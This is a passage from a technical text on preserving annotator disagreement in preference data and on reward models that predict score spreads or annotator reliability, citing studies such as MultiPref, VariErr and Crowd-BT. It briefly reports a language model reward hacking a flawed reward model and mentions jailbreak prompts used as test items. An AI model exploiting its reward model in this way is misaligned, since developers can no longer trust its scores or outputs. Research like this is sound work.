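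For a fixed total of N judgments, asking each person more often never makes the mean more precise, because it reduces the number of people. With τ² = 4, ω² = 1 and 100 judgments, asking 100 people once gives a variance of (4 + 1)/100, or 0.05. Asking 50 people twice gives (8 + 1)/100, or 0.09. Reaching 0.05 while asking everyone twice would take 90 people and 180 judgments. The loss is smaller when people differ less. If τ² were 1 and ω² were 4, asking 50 people twice would raise the variance only from 0.05 to 0.06.

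With 100 people asked once, however, the study can estimate only the total variance of 5. Repeating the question for some of them is a compromise. In the table, the total stays at 100 judgments, τ² = 4, ω² = 1, and each person has equal weight in the mean. The last column is the standard error of the estimated within-person variance, as a percentage of its true value, assuming normal errors and no general shift between rounds.

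| People | Asked twice | Variance of the mean | Error in the within-person variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 0.050 | Cannot be estimated |
| 90 | 10 | 0.055 | 45% |
| 75 | 25 | 0.064 | 28% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.090 | 20% |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) finds a similar trade-off when language models do the rating. For a safety score based on 141 chatbot responses, the study projected that using three models as raters and three versions of the prompt, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five versions of the prompt and eight repeats of every rating would cost 120 times as much as the original and reduce the error by only another 5%. Repeats did let Messing separate a rater's reaction to a particular case from random variation between calls. They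 are also easier to interpret than human repeats, because a language model has no memory of its earlier answer when called afresh.

A large annotation project can spread the repeats across many items. Ten repeats on one pair of responses give only a rough estimate of the within-person variance for that pair, but ten repeats on each of 100 pairs would estimate the average within-person variance to within about 4 or 5%, if the repeats are independent and the variance is similar from pair to pair. Finding out which pairs produce the most inconsistent answers would take many more repeats on each pair.

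## Collecting annotations that preserve disagreement

Repeats and crossed designs are useful only if a dataset keeps each person's answers. Many annotation projects reduce those answers to one label per item, often without first deciding whether the annotators were supposed to agree.

### Two aims of annotation

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation records what different people think, so annotators should give their own views. A researcher studying beliefs about hate speech needs labels of this kind. A social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive annotation, which applies one rule consistently, so annotators should follow the guidelines even where they disagree with them.

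Disagreement in a prescriptive project shows that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the developer should fix either problem. In a descriptive project, disagreement may reflect different beliefs or an annotator's mistake, and the labels alone don't show which.

Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and any two of them agreed on 73.9% of posts on average. Another group applied detailed guidelines and agreed on 93.7%. A control group, given only a short definition, judged whether each post met "the criteria for hate speech" and agreed on 72.5%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.20 for the first group, 0.78 for the group with detailed guidelines and 0.15 for the control group.

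As a rough estimate, if the guidelines had one right answer for every post, careless errors on about 3% of posts would account for all the disagreement in the group that used them. The same error rate would explain only about 6 of the 26 percentage points of disagreement in the descriptive group. However, detailed guidelines may also have made people more attentive, so the descriptive group could have made more careless errors.

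Members of the control group, who were asked to apply a rule but weren't given one, disagreed about as much as the people who gave personal opinions, and on much the same posts. A developer who asks which response is more "helpful", without saying how to weigh detail against brevity, will probably get a similar mixture of opinions.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on for each item. If they did, a developer could see whether two people had applied different rules or the same rule differently, which even detailed guidelines don't show on their own.

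### What majority votes, filtering and adjudication delete

Keeping only the majority vote discards the disagreement between annotators. Suppose 70% of people firmly prefer A to B and the rest firmly prefer B. Three annotators chosen at random will disagree 63% of the time, and each time the vote will overrule one of them.

Filtering deletes whole items. If a developer has many pairs like this one and keeps only those with a unanimous vote, 37% remain, and A wins 93% of those. A view held by 30% of people then appears in only 7% of the data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a case of this in HelpSteer2, a dataset of scored chatbot responses. Its developers collected about 12,000 pairs but left those with high disagreement out of the original release of about 10,000. Anyone who measured agreement on that release would have overestimated it.

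Adjudication deletes people's original answers. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which annotators discuss their reasons, converge on one label, and treat any label that changed as an error. The record doesn't show whether an annotator changed a label because they had overlooked a word or because they gave way to a more confident colleague.

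All three procedures can make sense in a prescriptive project, where the developer wants one right answer, but in a descriptive project they remove the information the developer set out to collect.

### The case for treating disagreement as signal

Much of this argument developed in research on language processing. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in the 2010s that disagreement between annotators can reveal that a text is vague or ambiguous, and that this information can help a model. In a 2015 article, they rejected the idea that every example has one correct label and proposed using the distribution of labels across a crowd instead, which they called crowd truth.

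Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether such disagreement would go away with more data. They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which developers had usually treated as having right answers. They collected about 50 ratings for each of nearly 500 sentence pairs, on a sliding scale instead of in fixed categories. Disagreement persisted as they added ratings and when they varied how much surrounding context people saw.

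They then looked for more than one cluster of opinion. For each sentence pair, they fitted a single normal curve and a mixture of several to the ratings, and checked which better predicted held-out ratings. If people share one view and make small errors, one curve should be enough. In about a fifth of the pairs, the mixture had a substantial second cluster.

A split that persists as ratings accumulate is, alone, only weak evidence of disagreement between people, because a constant rate of slips would also leave the split unchanged. Two separate clusters of ratings are stronger evidence, because they are harder to explain by small errors around a common view. Proving that the clusters consist of different people would still require asking the same people again.

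If variation is legitimate, it also affects how developers test their systems. In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) observe that datasets with several annotations per item were becoming more common, as were models that use them, and call for evaluation to take disagreement into account too. A test with one correct answer per item penalises a model for giving an answer that many people would accept. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) brings these arguments together under the term "human label variation", which covers disagreement, subjectivity and cases with several plausible answers. She argues that this variation affects data, modelling and evaluation. The term usefully avoids implying that somebody made a mistake, but it groups causes that call for different remedies.

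### Why annotators prefer different responses

Zhang and colleagues examined these causes in chatbot comparisons. They obtained the individual annotations for HelpSteer2, in which three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5, and for MultiPref, in which four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs. They counted a pair as contested if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one expressed more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were contested, as were 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better.

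The researchers then read samples of contested pairs and classified the likely causes. A pair could have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt open to different interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
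| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections rather than annotator errors". The table gives this only limited support. Its last row covers chatbot mistakes that some annotators may have missed or considered minor, but no row covers annotators who misread a response or clicked the wrong button. The researchers inferred the causes afterwards, without asking the annotators. Because two responses nearly always differ in length, a slip could be mistaken for a preference about length. Classifying pairs on which everyone agreed would have shown how often the same differences appear without causing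 disagreement. The researchers agreed moderately with each other about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6 for both datasets.

The categories are still useful for deciding what else to ask. If two poems about refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" are both competent, the choice between them is probably a matter of taste. Each annotator's identity is then worth keeping, because a developer can use it to look for the same taste in that person's other choices.

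For the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response describes the database in the first person, and the other imitates its command line. Annotators have to guess which the user wanted, and two people with the same tastes can guess differently. If the prompt caused the disagreement, adding a sentence that states the user's aim should remove much of it. Annotators who judge answers to their own prompts don't have to guess what the user wanted.

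Annotators may agree about the user's aim but interpret "helpful" differently, which needs a separate check. Asking them to score accuracy, detail and tone, as well as make an overall choice, can show whether they rate these qualities differently or give them different weight. Showing annotators their own answers again, preferably with the reasons they gave at the time, makes plain mistakes easier to find.

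### How reward models treat contested pairs

Reward models trained on these datasets did not distinguish contested pairs from those on which annotators agreed. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict the aggregated scores from 1 to 5. On new pairs, the average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 when annotators agreed on the better one and 0.86 when most called it a tie. When annotators had strong and opposite preferences, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for a tie.

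Bradley–Terry models did no better. If they had learned where people disagree, they would have given contested pairs smaller score gaps than agreed ones. A randomly chosen contested pair had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair 46% of the time for MultiPref and 48% for HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual label instead of the majority label changed these figures to 44% and 49%.

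Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap in reward between two responses. Keeping all the labels might therefore have been expected to help, but a network scoring new responses has to recognise from the text that people will disagree. A striking difference between two responses may both divide annotators and produce a large gap in reward.

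The same problem affects evaluation, as one would expect from Basile and colleagues' argument. Developers often ask a language model to choose the better of two responses. Zhang and colleagues found that one such evaluator named a winner in 73.8% of contested MultiPref pairs, compared with 73.1% of pairs on which people agreed. They also examined the 50 prompts that one of their models predicted would be most divisive in WildBench, a set of test prompts from real users. In 21 of these, some responses complied with the request and others refused, and the evaluator always preferred the ones that complied. It would therefore give a model a lower score for following a developer's policy of refusing whenever some users would object.

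### Explaining a label and checking it later

Weber-Genzel and colleagues built the VariErr NLI dataset to separate mistakes from legitimate variation by asking the annotators themselves. Four annotators labelled 500 items by whether a statement followed from a text, contradicted it, or did neither. They could choose more than one label and had to write a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who had written it. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

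In one item, the text says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement says they can cost as much as $5. Two of the four annotators answered "neither" because the text gives no maximum price, and everyone accepted their explanations. A third answered that the statement followed from the text, but all four later rejected that answer, including the person who had given it. The fourth answered "contradiction" because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, and later rejected this explanation, although two colleagues accepted it.

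| | Before checking | Accepted by their own writers | Accepted by most of the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 (88.6%) | 1,601 (82.8%) |
| Different labels across the 500 items | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Agreement between annotators (1 is perfect) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Writers withdrew about one in nine of their own explanations, so some of the original variation came from labels that people would not defend. But an average of 1.5 different labels per item survived this check, so many disagreements remained after people had considered one another's reasons. The rates would probably differ in an ordinary dataset, because the items came from a collection chosen for disagreement. The agreement figure in the last column is also less impressive than it looks, because removing labels that most colleagues reject is bound to increase agreement.

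VariErr also provides evidence against treating unpopular labels as mistakes. An earlier project had collected labels from 100 crowdworkers for each of the same items. Of the 100 VariErr labels with the least support from those crowdworkers, only 35 were errors by the researchers' definition. That is well above the overall rate of 15%, so low support is some evidence of error, but deleting the least popular labels would mostly have removed ones that somebody still endorsed.

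### Whether self-checks measure truth or commitment

Annotators who accept their own explanations may be right, or may just be committed to them. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed VariErr in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* and found signs of commitment. Labels on ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus, partly because the researchers used the pattern of annotations to identify which items were ambiguous. But the odds that annotators would reject their own labels were about a third lower on those items. If self-rejection measured only mistakes, harder items should have produced more of it. Chew and colleagues suggest that people saw their own choices on ambiguous items as coherent even when others disagreed.

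Rejection also depended heavily on who was checking. Chew and colleagues estimate that an annotator one standard deviation stricter than average would reject about 21% of their own labels on a typical item, while one who was one standard deviation more lenient would reject only about 2%. Another part of the analysis, which covers everyone's verdicts on everyone's labels, suggests that the stricter annotators had not simply made more mistakes. The typical acceptance rate there was about 90%. A change of one standard deviation in either direction in the checker's strictness moves that rate to 76% or 97%, while the same change in the person who wrote the label moves it only to 89% or 92%. If some annotators had been much more error-prone, their colleagues should have rejected their labels much more often.

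Four people are too few to estimate such differences precisely, but the pattern implies that self-checks largely measure how readily people withdraw an answer. They can miss a mistake that someone confidently repeats. They can also count a reasonable answer as an error if other people's explanations persuade the person who gave it to withdraw it, as may have happened with the newspaper price.

Some pairs of annotators accepted each other's labels more often than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues treat this as evidence that people shared consistent interpretations, though they note that a shared rule of thumb or similar training could produce the same pattern. The 16 pairings in their model also include each annotator checking their own labels, so leniency towards their own work could explain part of the effect.

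Explanations are still useful even if the verdicts on them are imperfect. A developer can learn from them that one annotator read "5 or 6 cents" as the price and another read it as the lowest possible price, which the labels alone would not show.

### The risk of preserving carelessness

A dataset that preserves all disagreement also preserves disagreement caused by carelessness. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, but one answer in ten is a random click. A's share is then 95%, and with four annotators, at least one chooses B in about 19% of such pairs. A project like MultiPref could therefore record many contested pairs even if everyone had the same taste, although Zhang and colleagues' rule would exclude some of them if the stray votes were only slight preferences. A language model trained to reproduce the recorded shares would learn to give B 5% of the time, even though nobody prefers it.

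This is a good reason not to treat every dissenting vote as a perspective that deserves representation, but a weaker reason to delete the votes. A developer who keeps individual answers can still calculate a majority label, remove suspicious answers or estimate each annotator's reliability, but can't recover those answers from the majority label alone. If some questions are repeated, the developer can also filter out annotators who contradict themselves instead of those who disagree with others, which is a better test of carelessness, though not a conclusive one.

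Röttger and colleagues accept that disagreement in descriptive data may be error, and see this as a difficulty for their approach. In a prescriptive project, the original answers are also worth keeping, because they show where annotators misunderstood the rules.

### What existing datasets record

Even when a dataset keeps individual answers, the possible analyses depend on whether people answered the same items, whether they answered any item twice, and what they said about their choices.

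| Dataset | Task | People per item | Same person asked again | Further information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | Score chatbot responses, mostly to one's own prompts | Usually one | Some accidental repeats | Background survey, comments on conversations |
| DICES | Assess the safety of conversations with a chatbot | 60 or more | No planned repeats | Demographics, types of harm |
| MultiPref | Compare two responses | 4 | No planned repeats | Strength of preference |
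| HelpSteer2 | Score two responses separately | 3–5 | No planned repeats | Scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity |
| PluriHarms | Rate how harmful prompts are | 100 | Similar prompts only | Annotators' traits |
| VariErr NLI | Label whether a statement follows | 4 | Own explanations checked later | Written reason for each label |

PRISM links the scores given by about 1,500 people in 75 countries to their survey answers. Because each person scored many responses, a developer can study whether someone tends to like long answers or cautious ones. People usually wrote their own prompts, which reduces misunderstandings about what the user wanted. But it also means that different people rarely scored the same response, so a low score could reflect the person, the topic or the quality of the response. The accidental repeats are too few and too unusual for measuring ordinary inconsistency.

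DICES and PluriHarms, by contrast, have 60 or 100 people per item, so they can show how people divide on an item, whether groups differ, and which people are generally severe. But each person answers an item only once, so their lasting view of it can't be separated from momentary error. Both datasets concern harm or safety, and their results may not carry over to preferences about style.

MultiPref resembles ordinary reward-model data more closely, and its annotator identifiers let a developer look for consistent tastes across pairs. However, four votes give only a rough estimate of how people divide on any one pair. If people divide 70–30, four random annotators are unanimous about a quarter of the time and evenly split about a quarter of the time. HelpSteer2's individual scores have a similar limitation, but its separate scores for qualities such as verbosity can help explain an overall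 judgement. Analysing a person's taste across items also requires an annotator identifier that stays the same from item to item.

Newer preference datasets still include several votes on each comparison. Fang and colleagues use HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, both from 2025, alongside MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and report that all four contain many split votes. The votes in PersonalLLM come from models standing in for users, so the dataset is useful for testing methods but can't be used to measure how often people disagree or change their minds.

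More people per item usually means fewer items for the same money. Röttger and colleagues cite a toxicity study with 641 annotators but only 15 examples. A developer training a reward model needs far more variety, so it is probably more practical to collect a few answers for most pairs, many answers for a small shared set, and some repeats.

Chew and colleagues also recommend collecting repeated judgments, along with overlapping assignments and information about annotators, and expect the extra cost to be modest. Written reasons take longer to collect, but a developer could ask for them only on the pairs where annotators disagree.

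## Reward models that predict a spread of scores

Most preference datasets have no planned repeats and little information about why annotators disagreed. Some researchers have therefore kept the ordinary comparisons and changed the reward model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. Developers can see from a wide range that judgments of a response vary, but not why they vary, because these models learn from the same anonymous judgments as a Bradley–Terry fit.

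### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues call their version distributional preference learning. In its mean-and-variance form, a network reads a response and outputs a mean, m, and a standard deviation, s, which describe a normal distribution of scores. The model treats a comparison as one random draw from each response's distribution, and the higher draw wins. The likelihood of a choice of A over B is therefore

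P(A over B) = Φ([m(A) − m(B)] / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)).

If A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, A wins 74% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

This model is Thurstone's Case III, with unequal dispersions and no correlation, but a network supplies the values. A pooled fit tends to pull a divisive or confusing response towards the average of the others, whereas this model can leave the mean at its correct value and widen the spread.

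The categorical form replaces the normal curve with ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1 and gives each score a probability. Unlike a normal curve, it can have two peaks. The chance that A beats B is the total probability of the combinations in which A's score is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. Suppose A scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, while B has a 20% chance of scoring 0 and an 80% chance of scoring 4/9. A wins whenever it scores 1, which is half the time, and ties when both score 0, which is a tenth of the time. A's chance of beating B is therefore 0.5 + 0.05, or 55%.

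Both forms draw the two scores independently, but in practice the same annotator judges both responses. If people who like A also tend to like B, much of the variation in their tastes cancels out when they compare the two, so the fitted spread doesn't include it. A response that some people dislike can therefore get a narrow spread if those people dislike the alternatives about as much.

The range also differs from the uncertainty that comes from having too little data. With unlimited comparisons it would stay wide wherever answers vary. To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use a measure of explained variance:

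r² = (variance of the means across responses) / (variance of the means + average variance within responses).

If the mean scores have a variance of 4 across responses, and the variance of the scores within each response averages 1, r² is 0.8. They interpret the remaining 0.2 as the share of variation that hidden context causes.

### Two sets of instructions in one dataset

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In half of its comparisons, annotators chose the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained the reward model on both halves together, without labels showing which instruction the annotator had followed in each comparison.

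At first the models could predict the labelling instruction from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were written to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. After that, the prompt no longer indicated which instruction had been used.

For the mean-and-variance form, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 on the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 on the merged set. For the categorical form, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both forms detected the merger, since r² was lowest on the merged set in each case. But an r² value is hard to interpret on its own, because 0.53 was the result for the merged set with one form and for the harmlessness instruction alone with the other.

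Part of the difficulty is that annotators only compared responses to the same prompt. Their choices don't determine how the means for one prompt relate to those for another, yet r² uses the variance of the means across all prompts. If compared responses differed as much as randomly chosen ones, and all scores were normally distributed, r² values of 0.77 and 0.89 would imply that two annotators agree 78% and 85% of the time, respectively. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original annotators in only 63% of cases when it followed the same instruction, though its judgments may also have differed systematically from people's.

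The researchers then used 187 jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering a request it should refuse. Each came with one safe and one harmful response. One prompt asked for an encyclopaedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the article a higher mean score than the refusal, but also a wider spread. Ranking the responses by a low quantile (the first percentile of each distribution) put the refusal first.

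| Reward model | Ranked by | Harmful response ranked first | Accuracy on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, helpfulness data only | Score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | Score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, merged data | Score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, merged data | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, merged data | First percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
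| Categorical, merged data | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, merged data | First percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the categorical model, using the low quantile reduced the number of harmful responses ranked first from 60 to 25, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The standard model ranked 47 harmful responses first, so the improvement over it was smaller and came with a drop of two percentage points in accuracy. The model trained only on harmlessness data ranked 7 first. When developers know which instruction an annotator followed, recording it is probably better than trying to infer its effects from the spread of scores.

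The experiment detected mixed instructions rather than differences between people, because the spread could have widened in the same way if a single annotator had alternated between the two instructions. In the researchers' synthetic test, options at one end of a line were worth either twice their position or nothing, with equal probability, and the fitted spread was wide only for those options. This test does not identify the cause either, since the switch between values could represent two kinds of people or one unreliable person.

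As in the group version of Thurstone's law, the fitted variance combines differences between people's stable tastes with momentary errors. Careless annotators can therefore produce the same spread as annotators whose tastes differ.

### Training on vote shares

When several people have compared the same pair, a developer can keep a single number and train it on the vote share instead of the majority label. If A wins by three votes to one, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

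−0.75 · log σ(d) − 0.25 · log σ(−d),

where d is A's score minus B's. The loss is lowest when d is log 3, or 1.10. With the majority label, the 0.25 term disappears and the loss keeps falling as d grows. Training on shares amounts to training on every vote, with each pair given equal weight.

Four voters split three to one for A 25% of the time when people are evenly divided and 29% of the time when nine in ten favour A, so the network has to learn to distinguish these cases by averaging over many similar pairs.

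Fang and colleagues compared the two kinds of label in 2026 using small Llama language models, which they tested on RewardBench and PPE-P, two benchmarks of response pairs in which one response counts as better. The Brier score below is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. A model that always predicted 50% would get 0.25. The last row uses additional data.

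| Training | MultiPref: RewardBench accuracy, Brier | MultiPref: PPE-P accuracy, Brier | HelpSteer3: RewardBench accuracy, Brier | HelpSteer3: PPE-P accuracy, Brier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 75.9%, 0.194 | 57.1%, 0.295 | 77.7%, 0.178 | 60.3%, 0.285 |
| Bradley–Terry, vote shares | 71.7%, 0.209 | 59.3%, 0.236 | 79.4%, 0.169 | 60.9%, 0.267 |
| Mean and variance, vote shares | 73.2%, 0.201 | 57.7%, 0.242 | 78.7%, 0.168 | 60.3%, 0.264 |
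| Mean and variance, vote shares and anchors | 80.4%, 0.167 | 58.2%, 0.239 | 83.8%, 0.141 | 61.4%, 0.246 |

Vote shares gave better probabilities than majority labels in three of the four tests, but majority labels were clearly better for MultiPref on RewardBench. When the researchers used the MultiPref reward models to train a language model, the version trained with the majority-label reward model deteriorated quickly. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which the language model learns to exploit flaws in the reward model. They also discarded every pair with an exactly even vote before training any of the reward models.

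Fang and colleagues found that training on vote shares produced smaller score gaps than training on majority labels. This is consistent with the earlier finding that reward models trained on every label didn't give contested pairs smaller gaps than agreed ones. Training on shares can shrink gaps in general without shrinking them more for contested pairs.

Developers sometimes call vote shares "soft labels", but the term has another use. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe developers converting one annotator's strength of preference into a probability, such as 0.75 for "slightly better". That 0.75 doesn't mean three in four people chose the response. The paper's method instead learns thresholds that separate "slightly better" from "better" by the difference between the two responses' scores. It makes better use of stated strength, but still gives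 each response one score.

### Adding anchors

Predicting a variance made little difference to the results above unless the model also had anchors. Fang and colleagues argue that comparisons alone don't determine the variance. As in a Bradley–Terry fit, adding a constant to all the means for one prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. When the model also predicts a variance, multiplying all of that prompt's means and standard deviations by the same positive number doesn't change them either.

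With only two responses per prompt, the share of people preferring each one also leaves unclear which response has the wider spread of scores. In the 74% example, A had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and B had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Swapping the standard deviations leaves the share at 74% but changes which response scores higher at the tenth percentile. Before the swap, B scores −0.64 and A scores −0.92. After it, A scores 0.36 and B scores −1.92. Only other comparisons involving similar responses can indicate which response has the wider spread.

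An anchor is a fixed level of quality. Fang and colleagues use two, and label each response by whether it exceeds the lower level, L, and the higher level, H. Suppose we know the probability that a response exceeds each level, and let z(L) and z(H) be the corresponding points on a standard normal curve. Then

s = (H − L) / (z(L) − z(H)) and m = L + s · z(L).

A response whose score exceeds levels of −1 and 1 with probabilities of 84% and 50%, respectively, has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If the probabilities are 98% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 1. The two probabilities determine the mean and standard deviation regardless of which other responses it is compared with.

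The method recovered the means and standard deviations of utility in a simulation that drew anchor labels from the true distributions. For the real datasets, the anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from one of two DeepSeek language models. The language models rated each response on six qualities, including accuracy, completeness and safety, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score. They placed the anchors at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores.

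These labels are a poor substitute for the probabilities in the proof. Each source gives a response one fixed score, so its labels don't reflect differences between people or occasions. If the network could predict the score perfectly, a spread of zero would fit the anchor labels best, however much people disagreed. Any spread the labels support reflects the network's error in predicting the automated judge's score.

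In the table, where the labels come from the smaller DeepSeek model, adding anchors raised RewardBench accuracy by seven points on MultiPref and five on HelpSteer3. But the other models in the table were trained without the automated judge's labels, so some of the gain may come from those labels rather than from a better estimate of the variance. On PPE-P, the anchored MultiPref model was slightly less accurate than plain Bradley–Terry training on vote shares. The benchmarks also record only one winner per pair, so they can't show whether the predicted spread is wide where people disagree.

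### One wide peak or two

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a reward model that rates each response from 1 to 9, using the probabilities that a language model assigns to the nine digits as a distribution over scores. The paper interprets a wide distribution as uncertainty in human judgment, and one with several peaks as disagreement between annotators.

The shape of the predicted spread can't reliably separate individual error from disagreement between people. One person who is strict on some days and lenient on others can produce two peaks, and a public whose tastes differ by degrees can produce one wide peak. The training rule adds to the problem because it counts a choice as explained only when the chosen response gets a strictly higher rating. Suppose annotators choose between A and B by tossing a coin. The loss is then lowest if the two ratings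 never tie and each response wins half the time. Rating A at 5 and splitting B equally between 4 and 6 achieves this, as does splitting B equally between 1 and 9. In both cases B has two peaks, even though the annotators aren't divided into groups with different preferences.

The training data couldn't settle the matter either, because it consisted of about 130,000 pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without vote counts. The evidence for the model is its accuracy. Replacing its loss with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same language model lowered benchmark scores by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points.

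A second version adds the labels "good" (ratings of 7–9), "normal" (4–6) and "bad" (1–3), which resemble Fang and colleagues' anchors. The labels moved scores for 100 good responses and 100 bad ones towards opposite ends of the scale. This is useful for a mathematical answer that is right or wrong. But if half the audience loves a joke and half hates it, no single label is correct, and training on one would hide the disagreement.

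### What a low quantile does

Fang and colleagues also tried ranking responses by low quantiles of their predicted scores. For each of 500 prompts, they generated up to 64 responses, picked the one with the best score at the chosen quantile, and scored it with another reward model. Lower quantiles gave better average scores. Whether the same rule would benefit people depends on where the spread in predicted scores comes from.

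Suppose A has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, while B has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. At the tenth percentile, A scores 1.2 and B scores 2.7, so the rule picks B.

If the spread is momentary error and the means are correct, everyone's stable utility is 5 for A and 4 for B, so picking B leaves everyone one unit worse off and protects nobody. Penalising spread can still be sensible when data are limited, because the highest of 64 estimated means is likely to be an overestimate, and responses that people judge inconsistently may have the least reliable means. The penalty then guards against picking a response because its mean was overestimated. This may be why low quantiles helped in Fang and colleagues' test, since the reward model that did the final scoring could not reflect differences between people.

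If the spread is disagreement, a tenth of people value A at 1.2 or less, and a tenth value B at 2.7 or less. Picking B lowers average utility by one but raises utility at the bottom of the range. This gives priority to people whom a response would serve badly, and some developers will have good reasons to do that. In the jailbreak experiment, the rule suited a third situation, in which a low score under one instruction should be enough to reject a response that scores well under the other.

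Scoring by a low quantile doesn't always protect the minority with most at stake. In the college-admissions example, mentioning the Pell Grant is worth −1 to 80% of students and 10 to the other 20%. If leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone, the tenth percentile is −1 for mentioning it and 0 for leaving it out, so the rule drops the information. If instead mentioning it is worth 0 to everyone, and leaving it out is worth 1 to the majority and −10 to the minority, the rule keeps the information, even though each student's gain or loss from the mention is unchanged and so is every vote.

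Comparisons of the two answers can't show which description is right. Asking a sample of students whether each answer is good enough on its own would provide some evidence, especially if the sample includes students who need the grant. An automated judge that gives each answer a single score can't replace the students.

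## Reward models that learn each annotator's taste and reliability

A wide predicted spread shows that judgments of a response vary, but not who made which judgment. If the data also record who made each comparison, a model can estimate how reliable each annotator is, what each annotator likes, or both. Either low reliability or different taste can often explain the same answers, so the estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions about what people have in common.

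### Reliability with one true answer

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to combine several observers' answers when nobody knows the correct ones. Their model assumes that every question has one true answer and that each observer has their own error rates. They fit it with expectation–maximisation (EM), which can start from the majority answers. EM estimates how often each observer departs from those answers, then re-estimates the true answers, giving more weight to observers who seem more accurate. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

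Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, applies this idea to comparisons. All annotators share one set of Bradley–Terry scores, s, and annotator k has a reliability η(k) between 0 and 1:

P(k chooses A over B) = η(k) · σ(s(A) − s(B)) + [1 − η(k)] · σ(s(B) − s(A)).

An annotator with a reliability of 1 follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. One with a reliability of 0.5 chooses at random, and one with a reliability of 0 reverses every answer, as someone might after confusing the two buttons.

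Suppose 100 people each compare a detailed response, A, with a brief one, B, for ten different prompts. Eighty consistently prefer the detailed responses, 20 consistently prefer the brief ones, and nobody chooses by mistake. Crowd-BT can fit these answers almost perfectly by scoring the detailed responses much higher and giving the 80 a reliability of 1 and the 20 a reliability of 0. It could fit them equally well by scoring the brief responses much higher and treating the 80 as reliably wrong, so analysts usually assume that most annotators are right more often than not.

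Under that assumption, votes for B from the 20 count as evidence for A. In a simplified version, one response in each pair is truly better. After ten pairs, a cautious estimate that adds one right and one wrong answer to everyone's record gives the 80 an accuracy of 11/12 and the 20 an accuracy of 1/12. By Bayes' rule, each vote for B from one of the 20 then multiplies the odds that A is better by 11. If only five people compare an eleventh pair, all from the 20, and all choose B, the model's odds that A is better are 11⁵, or about 161,000 to one. A model that doesn't allow reliabilities below 0.5 would give the votes of the 20 no weight, so its scores would still reflect only what the 80 want.

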